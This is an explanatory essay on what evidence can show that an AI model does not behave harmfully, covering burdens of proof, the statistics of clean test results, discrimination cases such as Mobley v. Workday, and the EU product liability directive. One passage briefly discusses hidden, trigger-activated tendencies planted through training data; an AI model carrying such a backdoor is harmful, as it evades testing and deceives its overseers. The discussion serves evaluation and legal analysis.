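# Proving that an AI model does not do something: legal burdens and the evidence that can meet them

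## What it means to prove that a model does not do something

The developer of an AI system sometimes has to show that the system does not do something harmful. For example, a company that sells a hiring model may have to show that the model does not disadvantage women, and a company whose chatbot gave medical advice may have to show that the advice did not injure the person who followed it. These duties come from discrimination law, product liability law and rules that require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Most of the evidence a developer can offer is that it looked for the behaviour and did not find it. The strength of that evidence depends on how much the developer has to rule out and how good the search was.

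### Models, behaviours and tendencies

A language model is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Given some text, the model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The surrounding software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so the same question can get a different answer each time. An operator can remove most of this randomness by always taking the most likely token, but the wording of the question, the earlier conversation and even rounding differences between computers can still change a token, and every later token depends on it. Many models also act by writing commands that other software carries out, and their actions vary for the same reasons. A statement that a model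 "does not" do something is therefore usually a statement about probabilities.

Behaviour here means what the model outputs or does on some occasion. A capability is what it can do under favourable conditions. A tendency, which researchers also call a propensity, is what it is inclined to do when it has several options. For example, a model may be able to write a convincing fraudulent email and have written one on one occasion, but almost never do so.

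Capability alone predicts behaviour poorly. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) defines propensities as "systematic tendencies in model behaviour" and reports tests for four of them: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and ultracrepidarianism (the habit of giving opinions beyond one's knowledge). Systems with similar capabilities performed differently on tasks, in predictable ways, because their propensities differed. A follow-up, *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026), extends the method to more traits. The experimenter uses instructions to shift a model to levels from −3 to +3, scores its answers against the trait range marked for each test item, and estimates the model's level of the trait. The estimate depends on the model's behaviour during the test, so it would miss a tendency that the model does not show there.

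### Who has to prove what, and how firmly

"Burden of proof" covers two duties, which Prakken and Sartor distinguish in *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof*. The burden of production is the duty to put forward enough evidence to make the issue worth deciding. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the decision-maker, and the party that carries it loses if doubt remains once all the evidence is in. In their example, a plaintiff proves that the defendant accepted an offer, and the defendant replies that she was insane at the time. If she produces no evidence of insanity, the judge rules against her on that point as a matter of law. If she produces some, but the evidence on both sides balances, she still loses because she carries the burden of persuasion for the insanity exception.

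Prakken and Sartor also describe a tactical burden, which no legal rule assigns. It falls on whichever party would probably lose if the hearing stopped now, and it can shift between the parties many times. A developer can face a tactical burden even when the claimant bears both legal burdens. The developer then only needs to raise enough doubt about the claim, which is much easier than proving that the behaviour is absent.

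The standard of proof determines how convinced the decision-maker has to be. Civil courts in common-law countries ask whether a fact is more probable than not, and criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. The standard for the burden of production is far lower. Whatever the standard, the decision-maker must answer yes or no. In the English case *In re B (Children)* (2008), Lord Hoffmann described the law as "a binary system in which the only values are 0 and 1", with no room for a finding that something might have happened. If a developer carries the burden of persuasion and the court thinks the fact is only as likely as not, the developer loses the point, just as it would if it had offered no evidence.

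A presumption can change who is in that position. A presumption is a conclusion that the court must draw once a party has shown certain other facts. For example, if a letter was properly posted, the court will presume that it arrived. Contrary evidence can defeat a rebuttable presumption, but legal systems differ on how much is needed. The notes to North Dakota Courts' *Rule 301. Presumptions in a Civil Case Generally* (2014) describe two theories. Under the first, the presumption moves the burden of persuasion to the opponent. Under the second, called the "bursting bubble" theory, the presumption disappears once the opponent produces enough evidence for a reasonable juror to doubt the presumed fact.

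Close cases depend on whether a presumption shifts the burden of persuasion or only the burden of producing evidence. In *Dick v. New York Life Insurance Co.* (1959), a man with accidental-death cover had died of a gunshot wound. North Dakota law presumed an accident and required the insurer to prove suicide, so the insurer would lose if the evidence was evenly balanced. Under the bursting-bubble theory, the claimant would lose on the same evidence. North Dakota still shifts the burden of persuasion. The federal rule, whose text and drafting history appear in Justia's *Rule 301*, shifts only the burden of producing evidence, unless a statute provides otherwise. If an AI developer were in the insurer's place, a credible test report might be enough to rebut the presumption under the federal default, leaving the claimant to prove the point, while in North Dakota the developer would have to persuade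 the factfinder that the presumed fact was untrue.

### The saying that nobody can prove a negative

Many people would call the developer's task impossible. In *You can show something is definitely dangerous, but not definitely safe* (2011), the journalist Standage complains of constant demands that a technology be "proven to do no harm". Standage considers this impossible in the way that proving there are no black swans is impossible. In *You Can Prove a Negative* (2005), the philosopher Steven Hales calls the popular belief that one can't prove a negative "flatly, 100% wrong" and argues that one can prove a negative to the same extent as anything else.

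Both are partly right, and a contributor to AskPhilosophers explains why. Universal claims are hard to prove, whether or not they contain the word "not". "Every elk likes mushrooms" is as hard to establish as "no swan is black", and a single counterexample disproves either. But someone can check that "there is no black swan on this pond this morning" by walking around the pond.

Courts regularly deal with negatives about a limited set of events. Prakken and Sartor explain that once a murder defendant has produced some evidence of self-defence, the prosecution has to prove beyond reasonable doubt, the law's highest standard, that the defendant did not act in self-defence. Prosecutors can meet this burden because it concerns one encounter between particular people.

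A bounded negative is a claim that a behaviour is absent, or rarer than a stated rate, under stated conditions of use. An unbounded negative is a claim that the behaviour will not occur under any input or circumstance. Testing cannot establish an unbounded negative for a language model because there are too many possible inputs. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 different prompts of just 100 tokens, and real prompts are much longer. Mathematical proof can sometimes cover every input without trying each one, but only for narrow properties. Standage's complaint is therefore fair against a demand for unconditional proof of "no harm", but not against a demand for proof that a particular harm is rare in a particular use.

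### Four different negatives

Suppose a bank runs a customer-service chatbot, and the worry is that it will disclose one customer's account details to another. The bank might want to deny this in any of four senses.

- The *rate claim*: in normal use, disclosure is rarer than a stated rate, say one conversation in 100,000. This allows for some failures, and much hangs on what counts as normal use.
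- The *incident claim*: on the occasion in dispute the chatbot disclosed nothing, or it did but the fraudster got the details some other way. This concerns a single past event.
- The *incapacity claim*: the chatbot cannot disclose the details even when skilled people push it to, with trick questions, extra tools or further training. The firmest ground for it would be that the chatbot has never had access to account data.
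- The *hidden-tendency claim*: the chatbot has no disposition to disclose that stays quiet under ordinary testing and comes out under some special condition, such as a phrase that a rogue engineer planted in its training data.

Evidence for one of these claims can be nearly worthless for another. A bank that holds ten million conversations a year, at exactly one disclosure per 100,000, should expect about a hundred disclosures. That rate is excellent, but any given claimant may still be one of the hundred. One proven disclosure disproves the incapacity claim but not the rate claim. A chatbot with a hidden tendency may have a clean record only because nobody has yet typed the phrase that triggers it.

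The incapacity claim is the strongest of the four, because a model that cannot do something did not do it last March and has no tendency to do it now. But most developers cannot truthfully make this claim about a general-purpose model. The hidden-tendency claim is the closest to an unbounded negative, because the tester does not know which conditions to try. It becomes manageable only when someone narrows it, for instance to triggers of a certain type.

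### When a clean result is evidence of absence

Forensic scientists often search for a trace and fail to find it. In *When does absence of evidence constitute evidence of absence?* (2018), Thompson and Scurich warn them that it can be misleading to dismiss such results, as people tend to, with the aphorism that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. An essay on the site Read the Sequences explains why in terms of probability. The probability one holds before a test is the average of the probabilities one would hold after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. So if an alarm from the test would raise the probability that the behaviour is present, the lack of an alarm must lower it.

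Sober, a philosopher of science who examined the aphorism "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" in 2009, measures how strongly an observation supports a hypothesis by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Sober uses fishing as one example of how a method of observing can affect what is observed. A net with a wide mesh catches no small fish whether or not the lake is full of them, so its catch is not evidence of whether the lake contains small fish.

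For a test of a model, write *p* for the prior probability that the behaviour is present, *d* for the test's detection power (the probability that the test would find the behaviour if it were there) and *f* for the probability of a false alarm. After a clean result, Bayes' theorem gives

P(present | clean) = *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 models have the behaviour, so the prior is 20%, and that the test never raises a false alarm. The 800 models without the behaviour all pass. If the test has a detection power of 0.9, it catches 180 of the other 200 and misses 20, so 20 of the 820 models that pass, or about 2.4%, have the behaviour. If its power is only 0.3, it misses 140, and about 15% of the models that pass have the behaviour.

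| Detection power | Models with the behaviour that pass (of 200) | Probability of the behaviour after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 20% |
| 0.3 | 140 | 15% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 20 | 2.4% |
| 0.99 | 2 | 0.25% |

Real tests raise false alarms, so a clean result is evidence of absence only to the extent that the test's detection power exceeds its false-alarm rate. Medical research has often ignored this. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial of two treatments for internal bleeding that enrolled 100 patients, although the reported calculation called for 1,800. The trial had a 5% chance of reaching statistical significance if a clinically worthwhile difference existed. Its investigators declared the treatments equally effective, even though their confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage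 points. At the conventional threshold, a trial also produces a significant result about 5% of the time when there is no difference. On those figures, the negative result was equally likely whether or not a worthwhile difference existed, so it provided no evidence either way.

A string of such results doesn't settle much by itself either. Altman and Bland cite 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks. Only five reached significance, but an overview of all the trials found that the drugs cut mortality by 22%. Clean results from weak tests do add up when the tests miss the behaviour independently of each other. Ten such tests, each with power 0.3, would lower the 20% prior to about 0.7%. If all ten share one blind spot, the results after the first add nothing, and the probability that the model has the behaviour stays at 15%.

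Opposing sides will seldom agree on the prior. A claimant who starts with a 50% probability that the model has the behavior ends at about 9% after a clean test of power 0.9, while a developer who starts at 2% ends at 0.2%. They can still agree that the test cut the odds tenfold. Prakken and Sartor accept that a court could in principle compare such a probability with a numerical standard of proof, but they note that legal evidence usually lacks reliable numbers.

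Jurors seem to understand that a negative result means more when the test is more sensitive, but they seem to miss differences of degree. Thompson and colleagues ran two mock-jury experiments for *Evaluating Negative Forensic Evidence*, in which investigators had found no gunshot residue on a defendant accused of firing a gun. In the second, 420 people from a jury pool were told that the chance of detecting residue on someone who had fired was 0, 50, 60, 90 or 100%. They convicted more often at 0 or 50% than at 100%, but verdicts did not differ among the 50, 60 and 90% groups. By the arithmetic above, a negative result is much stronger evidence at a power of 0.9 than at 0.5, yet a developer that pays for the better test may get little credit for it from a jury.

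Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, objects to the view that missing evidence counts only when one would strongly expect to find it. Geologists who study the deep past rarely have that expectation but still argue from missing evidence. Brewer says such arguments are useful because they prompt researchers to investigate the surrounding assumptions, such as why a trace might not have survived. This is good advice for a developer's engineers, who can keep investigating how a test might have missed the behavior. It is less useful to a court, which has to decide on the evidence it has.

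How much a clean result proves therefore depends on the test's detection power, which varies with the claim being tested. Ten thousand ordinary customer conversations are a strong test for a leak that happens once in a hundred conversations, but a very weak one for a leak triggered only by a secret phrase. To measure power, testers need cases where they already know that the behaviour is present. A forensic laboratory can have someone fire a gun and then swab their hands. Similarly, a developer can deliberately train the behaviour into a copy of the model and check whether the test finds it, though a planted behaviour may be easier to find than one that arose by itself. Without such a measurement, the power could be anything from 0 to 1, so in the example with the 20% prior, a clean result leaves the probability of the behaviour anywhere between zero and 20%.

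## What discrimination law makes employers, lenders and AI vendors disprove

An applicant rejected by an employer or a bank usually learns little more than the result. Dawson's *Proving Discrimination* notes that unfavourable treatment is relatively easy to prove, but the reason for it is much harder. The employer, the bank or the company that sold them a model holds any records that would show the reason. Discrimination law therefore moves part of the burden of persuasion onto the respondent (the accused party), and European law moves more of it than US law does.

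### The burden shift in EU law

Three EU directives divide the burden of proof into the same two steps. Directive 2000/43 covers race and ethnic origin, Directive 2000/78 covers religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation at work, and Directive 2006/54 covers sex at work. The claimant first has to establish "facts from which it may be presumed that there has been discrimination". The respondent then has to prove that there was no breach, so the presumption shifts the burden of persuasion, as North Dakota's does. Lenders face the same rule for race, because Directive 2000/43 also covers goods and services, and for sex, under a separate 2004 directive. Directive 2000/78 covers only employment, so a borrower who suspects age discrimination cannot rely on it.

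Direct discrimination means treating a person worse because of a protected characteristic, such as sex. In such a case, the respondent has to prove an incident claim, for example that sex played no part in this decision about this applicant. Indirect discrimination, the European term for disparate impact, means using a neutral-looking practice that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. The parties then dispute a rate claim about the gap between groups, such as the difference between the shares of women and men a model shortlists. The claimant has to prove the gap, and once that is done, the respondent has to justify the practice. On either point, the side with the burden of proof loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

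### Opaque systems and refusals to disclose

The first step is hard for a claimant who cannot see how the company decides. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, addressed this problem in *Danfoss* (1989). Danfoss, a Danish manufacturer, paid individual supplements on top of a basic wage, using criteria that ICLR's *Handels-og Kontorfunktionærernes Forbund i Danmark v Dansk Arbejdsgiverforening* (1991) describes as "known only to employer". The employees' union used wage figures for 157 workers to show that the men earned 6.85% more on average. The Court held that when a pay system totally lacks transparency, and a woman shows that women earn less on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer must prove that its practice is not discriminatory. The Court had already condemned an opaque recruitment system because national courts could not supervise it, according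 to a digest by the Czech government's Odbor kompatibility s právem ES.

Danfoss knew its own criteria, but an employer that ranks candidates with a neural network may not know what the network responds to, and the vendor may not know either. This ignorance probably should not help the employer, since the Court's concern was that outsiders could not check the system. If women score lower on average across a large pool of candidates, the reasoning in *Danfoss* would probably require the employer to prove that the model does not discriminate. With no list of criteria to disclose, the employer would have to test the model's outcomes or justify the gap.

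A single rejected applicant has no group average to show a court. Galina Meister, a Russian-born software engineer in Germany, applied twice for the same kind of job at Speech Design, which rejected her both times without an interview or an explanation. She suspected discrimination by sex, age and ethnic origin, and asked for the file of whoever got the job. In *Judgment in Case C-415/10 Galina Meister v Speech Design Carrier Systems GmbH* (2012), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that she had no right to see it. But a national court could count the refusal among the facts that suggest discrimination, along with the company's failure to interview a candidate whose expertise it did not dispute. Germany's Federal Labour Court still rejected her claim in 2013. Under *Meister*, a court could therefore count a vendor's refusal to open its model against it, but the refusal alone may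 not be enough to shift the burden of proof.

Data protection law gives applicants another way to get information. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the customer's data. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. Such an explanation could help someone who suspects direct discrimination by a credit model. It is less useful for showing a gap between groups, which also requires other people's scores.

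### The United Kingdom and the *Bridges* case

Section 136 of the UK's Equality Act 2010 keeps the two steps. If the facts would allow a court to find a breach, absent another explanation, the court must do so unless the respondent shows that it did not commit the breach. The UK Supreme Court has been strict about the first step. In *Royal Mail v Efobi* (2021), a postman born in Nigeria had applied without success for more than 30 technical and managerial jobs at the company. Royal Mail did not call as witnesses the people who had rejected him. The Court held that the employment tribunal could draw a conclusion from their absence but did not have to, and the postman lost.

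The Court has been more generous to claimants who can show a gap but not its cause. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), ethnic-minority civil servants passed a promotion test at about 40% of the rate of their white colleagues, and nobody knew why. The Court held that indirect discrimination claimants do not have to explain why a practice disadvantages their group. A claimant with good outcome data could use this ruling against a hiring model without working out how the model reaches its scores.

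British public bodies have a further duty to consider, before and while they act, how to eliminate discrimination. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal applied this duty to software that compared the faces of passers-by with a police watchlist. The manufacturer would not reveal its training data, on grounds of commercial confidentiality. The Court found the refusal understandable but said it did not discharge the duty, which the police could not delegate. The police also relied on the officers who reviewed each match and on their own figures for false alerts. But the system had deleted the data of people it did not flag, so the police did not know the make-up of the crowd it had scanned and could not calculate how often it wrongly flagged each group.

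The police lost because they had never taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased. The Court did not find that it was. The duty required a serious attempt to check a rate claim, which is easier than proving any of the four negatives. The claimant in such a case formally carries the burden, but an authority with no test results has little evidence to answer with. The police later obtained a proper test from the National Physical Laboratory. In 2023 the laboratory found no statistically significant difference in false matches between ethnic groups when operators set the match threshold at 0.6 or above, but more false matches for Black people at lower settings. That supports a bounded negative, which the police can rely on only while they keep the threshold at 0.6 or above.

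### Treatment and impact in US law

US law gives the employer a much lighter burden when an individual alleges deliberate discrimination (disparate treatment). Under the usual framework, the applicant first shows some basic facts, for example that they were qualified and that the employer rejected them and kept looking. The employer then only has to produce evidence of a legitimate reason. In *Texas Department of Community Affairs v. Burdine* (1981), the Supreme Court held that the employer does not have to persuade the court that this was its actual reason. The negative at issue is again the incident claim, but the applicant has to prove discrimination and so loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. A record showing that a model gave the applicant a low score for missing skills might meet the employer's burden.

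Disparate impact works differently. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on job discrimination, sets out three steps:

1. The claimant proves that a practice causes a disparity. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) breaks this into a significant disparity, a specific practice and a causal link between them.
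2. The employer proves that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. It can avoid this step by proving that the practice did not cause the disparity.
3. The claimant can still win by proving that a less discriminatory alternative exists and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

At the first step, the statute lets a court treat a whole decision process as one practice if the claimant shows that its elements cannot be separated for analysis. A claimant may therefore be able to challenge a model's ranking without identifying which part of the model caused the disparity.

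The European and US rules differ most over alternatives. The table shows who loses on each point if the evidence is even.

| Point in dispute | EU and UK indirect discrimination | US Title VII disparate impact |
|---|---|---|
| Does the practice disadvantage the group? | Claimant | Claimant |
| Does the practice serve a sufficient need? | Respondent | Employer |
| Would a milder practice do the job? | Respondent | Claimant |

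In EU law, a respondent that seeks to justify a practice must show that it is necessary. A practice is not necessary if a milder one would serve as well, so the respondent has to address alternatives as part of its own case. In *Bilka-Kaufhaus* (1986), a German department store had excluded part-time workers, most of them women, from its pension scheme unless they had worked full time for 15 years. The Court of Justice required the store to show that the exclusion met a real need and was suitable and necessary for meeting it.

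Courts do not read this requirement literally. If they did, an AI developer would have to rule out every model that might have predicted job performance equally well with a smaller gap, which nobody can do. In *Hardys & Hansons v Lax* (2005), the English Court of Appeal said that an employer has to show that its arrangement was reasonably necessary despite the discriminatory effect, but not that no other arrangement was possible. In practice, a developer would probably answer with a record of the alternatives it tried and why it rejected them. In the US, the claimant has to show that a less discriminatory alternative exists, often without the data and computing power needed to train a rival model.

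### *Mobley v. Workday*

The leading US case on AI hiring concerns how these rules apply to a vendor. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software, and every employer rejected him. In 2023 he sued Workday but not the employers. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination in July 2024 but let the disparate-impact claims continue (Chang 2026, *Algorithm as Agent*). Federal law covers an employer's "agent" as well as the employer, and Lin held that Workday could be an agent because its software allegedly took part in hiring decisions by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

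In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a collective action. She treated Workday's recommendation system as a single policy, so one body of evidence could show whether it disadvantages older applicants. Workday then argued that the federal age discrimination statute does not let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims, as two federal appeals courts have held. HR Dive (2026) reported that Lin rejected this argument in March 2026. She refused to allow an immediate appeal in July, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

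The age claim also changes what Workday would have to prove. Under the age statute, an employer can defend a practice by showing that it rests on a reasonable factor other than age. In *Meacham v. Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the employer bears the burden of persuasion on this defence. The test is still easier to meet than business necessity, and it does not depend on whether a less discriminatory alternative existed. Workday would need the defence only if the applicants first proved a disparity. If the evidence on reasonableness were then evenly balanced, the defence would fail.

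Proving a disparity may be difficult. In May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protected Workday's bias tests, because its lawyers had selected the data and the purpose was legal advice. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that the judge also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, which she found Workday did not control. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and opposed a wider class action. Workday argues, among other things, that there is no evidence its AI scored most of these people and that the applicants' expert did not analyse age because the data contained no ages (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates,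 and Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

Workday also points out that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. This supports its argument that other things explain many of the rejections, but it is weak evidence that the features have no effect. People join such a case because employers rejected them, so their experiences would be mostly rejections whether or not the software made rejection more likely. A useful comparison would also include applicants who got interviews.

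The company told HR Dive that its AI recruiting tools "are not trained to use — or even identify — protected characteristics". This is close to an incapacity claim, and it bears mainly on intentional discrimination. A model that never receives an applicant's age can still disadvantage older people by relying on something that varies with age. Bussing notes in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that an address, a list of schools and a work history allow good guesses about race, age and gender.

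*Mobley* and *Danfoss* deal with missing information in opposite ways. US courts can order parties to hand over extensive evidence, but a claimant who still lacks proof may lose. The EU directives give claimants little right to evidence, but a company's secrecy can help shift the burden of proof to the company.

### The federal retreat and the state rules

Private claimants like Mobley matter more now that the federal government has pulled back from enforcing disparate-impact law. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy "to eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability in all contexts" and told agencies to give such cases low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal job discrimination law, had already taken down its guidance on AI hiring tools that January. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial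 Protection Bureau moved to remove disparate impact from its lending rules. The order cannot repeal a statute, and Chang stresses that Title VII's text on disparate impact is unchanged, so private claimants can still use it. The immediate effect on AI cases may also be smaller than it looks, because even before the order the EEOC had never itself sued over an employer's use of AI, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026).

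States have taken on some of the enforcement and rulemaking. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle allegations that its AI underwriting model disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. The California Civil Rights Council's rules on automated employment decisions took effect on October 1, 2025. They make evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to both claims and defences, including how good and how recent the testing was, what it found and what the employer did about it. They also require employers to keep data from these systems for four years. The claim in dispute is still about rates, and the rules leave the burdens of proof where they were. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the claimant loses on disparity and the employer loses on business necessity. But a claimant can now use an employer's lack of testing against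 it. A company that wants credit for its test results will generally have to disclose them rather than keep them privileged.

Connecticut adopted a milder version, which took effect on October 1, 2026. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that employers there cannot use the involvement of an AI tool as a defence, and that the state's civil rights commission may consider anti-bias testing but does not have to. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that produce a discriminatory effect. New York City requires a yearly independent bias audit of automated hiring tools but sets no score that a tool must reach, so an employer has to publish the results but does not have to prove that the tool does not discriminate. The state comptroller found in December 2025 that the city's enforcement had been ineffective.

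Colorado came closest to a general duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but repealed it before it took effect. The 2024 AI Act, which had been delayed to June 30, 2026, would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care against such discrimination, and would have presumed that companies following the Act's requirements had done so. Its replacement, SB 26-189, drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. It keeps disclosure and record-keeping duties that only the attorney general can enforce. The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It does not require a company to prove any of the four negatives,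 but the records a company must keep could become evidence in a claim under ordinary discrimination law.

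## What product liability law makes developers disprove

Product liability law compensates people injured by a defective product. In Europe the maker is liable even if it took all reasonable care, so a developer cannot win just by showing that it tested its model responsibly. It has to defeat the claim on the defect, the damage or the causal link between them. Claimants have traditionally had to prove all three, which is hard when only the developer can examine the neural network. New EU rules let courts presume the defect or the causal link in some cases, for products released from December 9, 2026. The developer then has to disprove what the court has presumed.

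### What the EU directive covers

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* replaces a 1985 directive written for physical goods. It defines products to include software (Article 4) and applies to products that reach the market after December 8, 2026 (Article 2). The 1985 directive still governs a product released in 2025, but a large update could bring an older chatbot under the new rules. The new directive's recitals, explanatory statements that precede the articles, treat a substantially modified product as new from the date of the change, even if the change came from a software update or the system's own continuous learning. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

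Only human beings can claim, and only for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, or the loss of non-professional data (Articles 5 and 6). A company that lost money on a chatbot's bad advice has no claim under these rules, nor does a woman whom a hiring model rejected because of her sex, unless the rejection also caused her one of these kinds of damage.

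Under Article 7, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. The court asks what the public at large may expect, not what the particular claimant expected. It considers who will use the product, how they will foreseeably use it, and whether the product can keep learning after release. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as the predictable behaviour of children. A maker cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable danger in a warning. A developer also cannot avoid it by arguing that nobody programmed the harmful behaviour, because under recital 32 a manufacturer that designs a product "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" is liable for harm that behaviour causes.

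Under this definition, a developer may have to prove that the model was as safe as the public could expect under foreseeable conditions of use, but not that it will never behave dangerously. The definition does not state an acceptable rate of dangerous behavior. For example, nobody has yet decided whether the public is entitled to expect that a chatbot will never encourage self-harm in conversations with distressed teenagers, or only that it will do so no more than once in a million such conversations. Recital 30 sets particularly high expectations for products such as life-sustaining medical devices.

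Under the same recital, a court can find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. The Court of Justice took this approach to pacemakers and implantable defibrillators in *Boston Scientific* (2015). All users of a given version of a hosted chatbot use the same trained network, so proof of a defect in one case might help many later claimants. A developer would probably reply that the defect appeared only under one customer's settings.

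### When the court presumes a defect or a causal link

Article 10(1) sets out the traditional rule that the claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. Under Article 9, once the claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The judge can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who may read a document or attend a hearing. Recital 42 extends disclosure to documents that the defendant has to create by compiling or classifying evidence it already has. A court could probably use this to make a developer summarise its past safety tests, but the wording does not seem to cover running new ones.

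Article 10(2) requires the court to presume a defect in any of three situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence that Article 9 obliges it to disclose.
- The claimant shows that the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage. Recital 46 includes products that lack the logging equipment the law requires.
- The claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances. The recital's example is a glass bottle that explodes.

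Under the directive, if a defendant withholds evidence it must disclose, the court presumes that the product is defective unless the defendant rebuts the presumption. This is much tougher than the rule in *Meister*, where a company's refusal to give a rejected applicant information was only one fact for the national court to weigh.

Under Article 10(3), if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with the defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage. Under Recital 47, courts should judge what is typical mainly from similar cases, but there are still few court decisions about injuries from chatbots.

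Article 10(4) is probably the most important provision for AI. It applies when the claimant still faces excessive difficulties after disclosure, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity. If the claimant also shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court must presume it. Recital 48 lists machine learning among the sources of complexity, along with causal links that a claimant could prove only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. The claimant has to argue that the difficulties are excessive but does not have to prove it. Most claimants in cases about neural networks should have a good argument on this point, so the parties will mainly dispute what counts as "likely".

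The directive does not define "likely". The recital contrasts it with the usual standard of proof, which it describes as often calling for "a high degree of probability". Suppose a judge thinks there is a 60% chance that a chatbot was defective. In a country whose courts require near certainty, the claimant would lose under the ordinary rule but could win with the presumption. Irish courts require only that a fact be more probable than not, so the claimant would win there without the presumption. If "likely" also means more probable than not, Article 10(4) adds little in Ireland. If it means something weaker, say a 40% chance, a presumption could arise even though the evidence slightly favours the developer.

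### What would rebut the presumption

Article 10(5) gives the defendant the right to rebut any of these presumptions but does not state whether the defendant must persuade the court that the presumed fact is untrue or only raise enough doubt. Recital 42 leaves the standard of proof to national law, so member states can differ on this point, as North Dakota's rule and the US federal one do. In Germany, section 292 of the Code of Civil Procedure ordinarily requires a party facing a statutory presumption to prove the opposite. A court elsewhere might accept less, so the same safety tests could rebut a presumption in one member state but not in another.

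A developer will usually do better to prevent the presumption from arising than to rebut it later. It can dispute that the claimant's difficulties are excessive, for example by giving the claimant's expert enough access to test the model, or it can dispute that a defect is likely. At that stage it faces only a tactical burden. If it waits until the presumption arises, it may carry the burden of persuasion on a point it cannot settle with its own records.

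When a court presumes a defect because a developer withheld its test results and incident reports, the developer may have held back evidence that would have shown the product was safe. A developer that never ran the tests is not much better off, because it has no results to offer in rebuttal.

### Defences that require another negative

Even if the claimant establishes defect, damage and causation, the defendant can escape liability by proving any of the exemptions listed in Article 11.

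One defence is that the defect probably did not exist when the product reached the market. A maker of physical goods can use it if, for example, a shop damaged the goods. Article 11(2) largely removes this defence for software. The defence is not available if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control, and "control" includes the ability to supply updates. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers has that ability for as long as it offers the service, so it cannot avoid liability by proving that the model was safe at launch and became dangerous after a later update. The position is less clear for a model that customers download and run themselves, since the developer may no longer be able to change their copies.

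A company that substantially modifies somebody else's product and then supplies it becomes liable as a manufacturer. It has a defence if it proves that the defect relates to a part it did not affect. This defence suits a car with a new radio and faulty brakes, but it fits a neural network badly because further training can adjust numbers throughout the network and alter behaviour the company did not mean to change. To use this defence, a company that retrains a general chatbot for medical use would probably need to show that the original model gave the same dangerous answers under comparable conditions.

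To use the development risk defence, the defendant has to prove that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. *The Development Risk Defence of the Consumer Protection Act 1987* (2009) explains that strict liability normally depends on whether a defect exists, rather than on whether the maker could foresee the danger, as in negligence. The defence brings back part of the question of foreseeability, with the burden of proof on the maker.

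The test is objective, so neither a developer's own ignorance nor that of its whole industry excuses it. In *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997), the Court of Justice held that the relevant knowledge includes the most advanced, provided that it was accessible when the product went into circulation. Advocate General Tesauro, who advised the court, said that a European manufacturer could not reasonably be expected to know of research published in Chinese in a local Manchurian journal that does not circulate outside the region. A developer therefore has to search well beyond its own files, but it does not have to prove that nobody knew of the defect.

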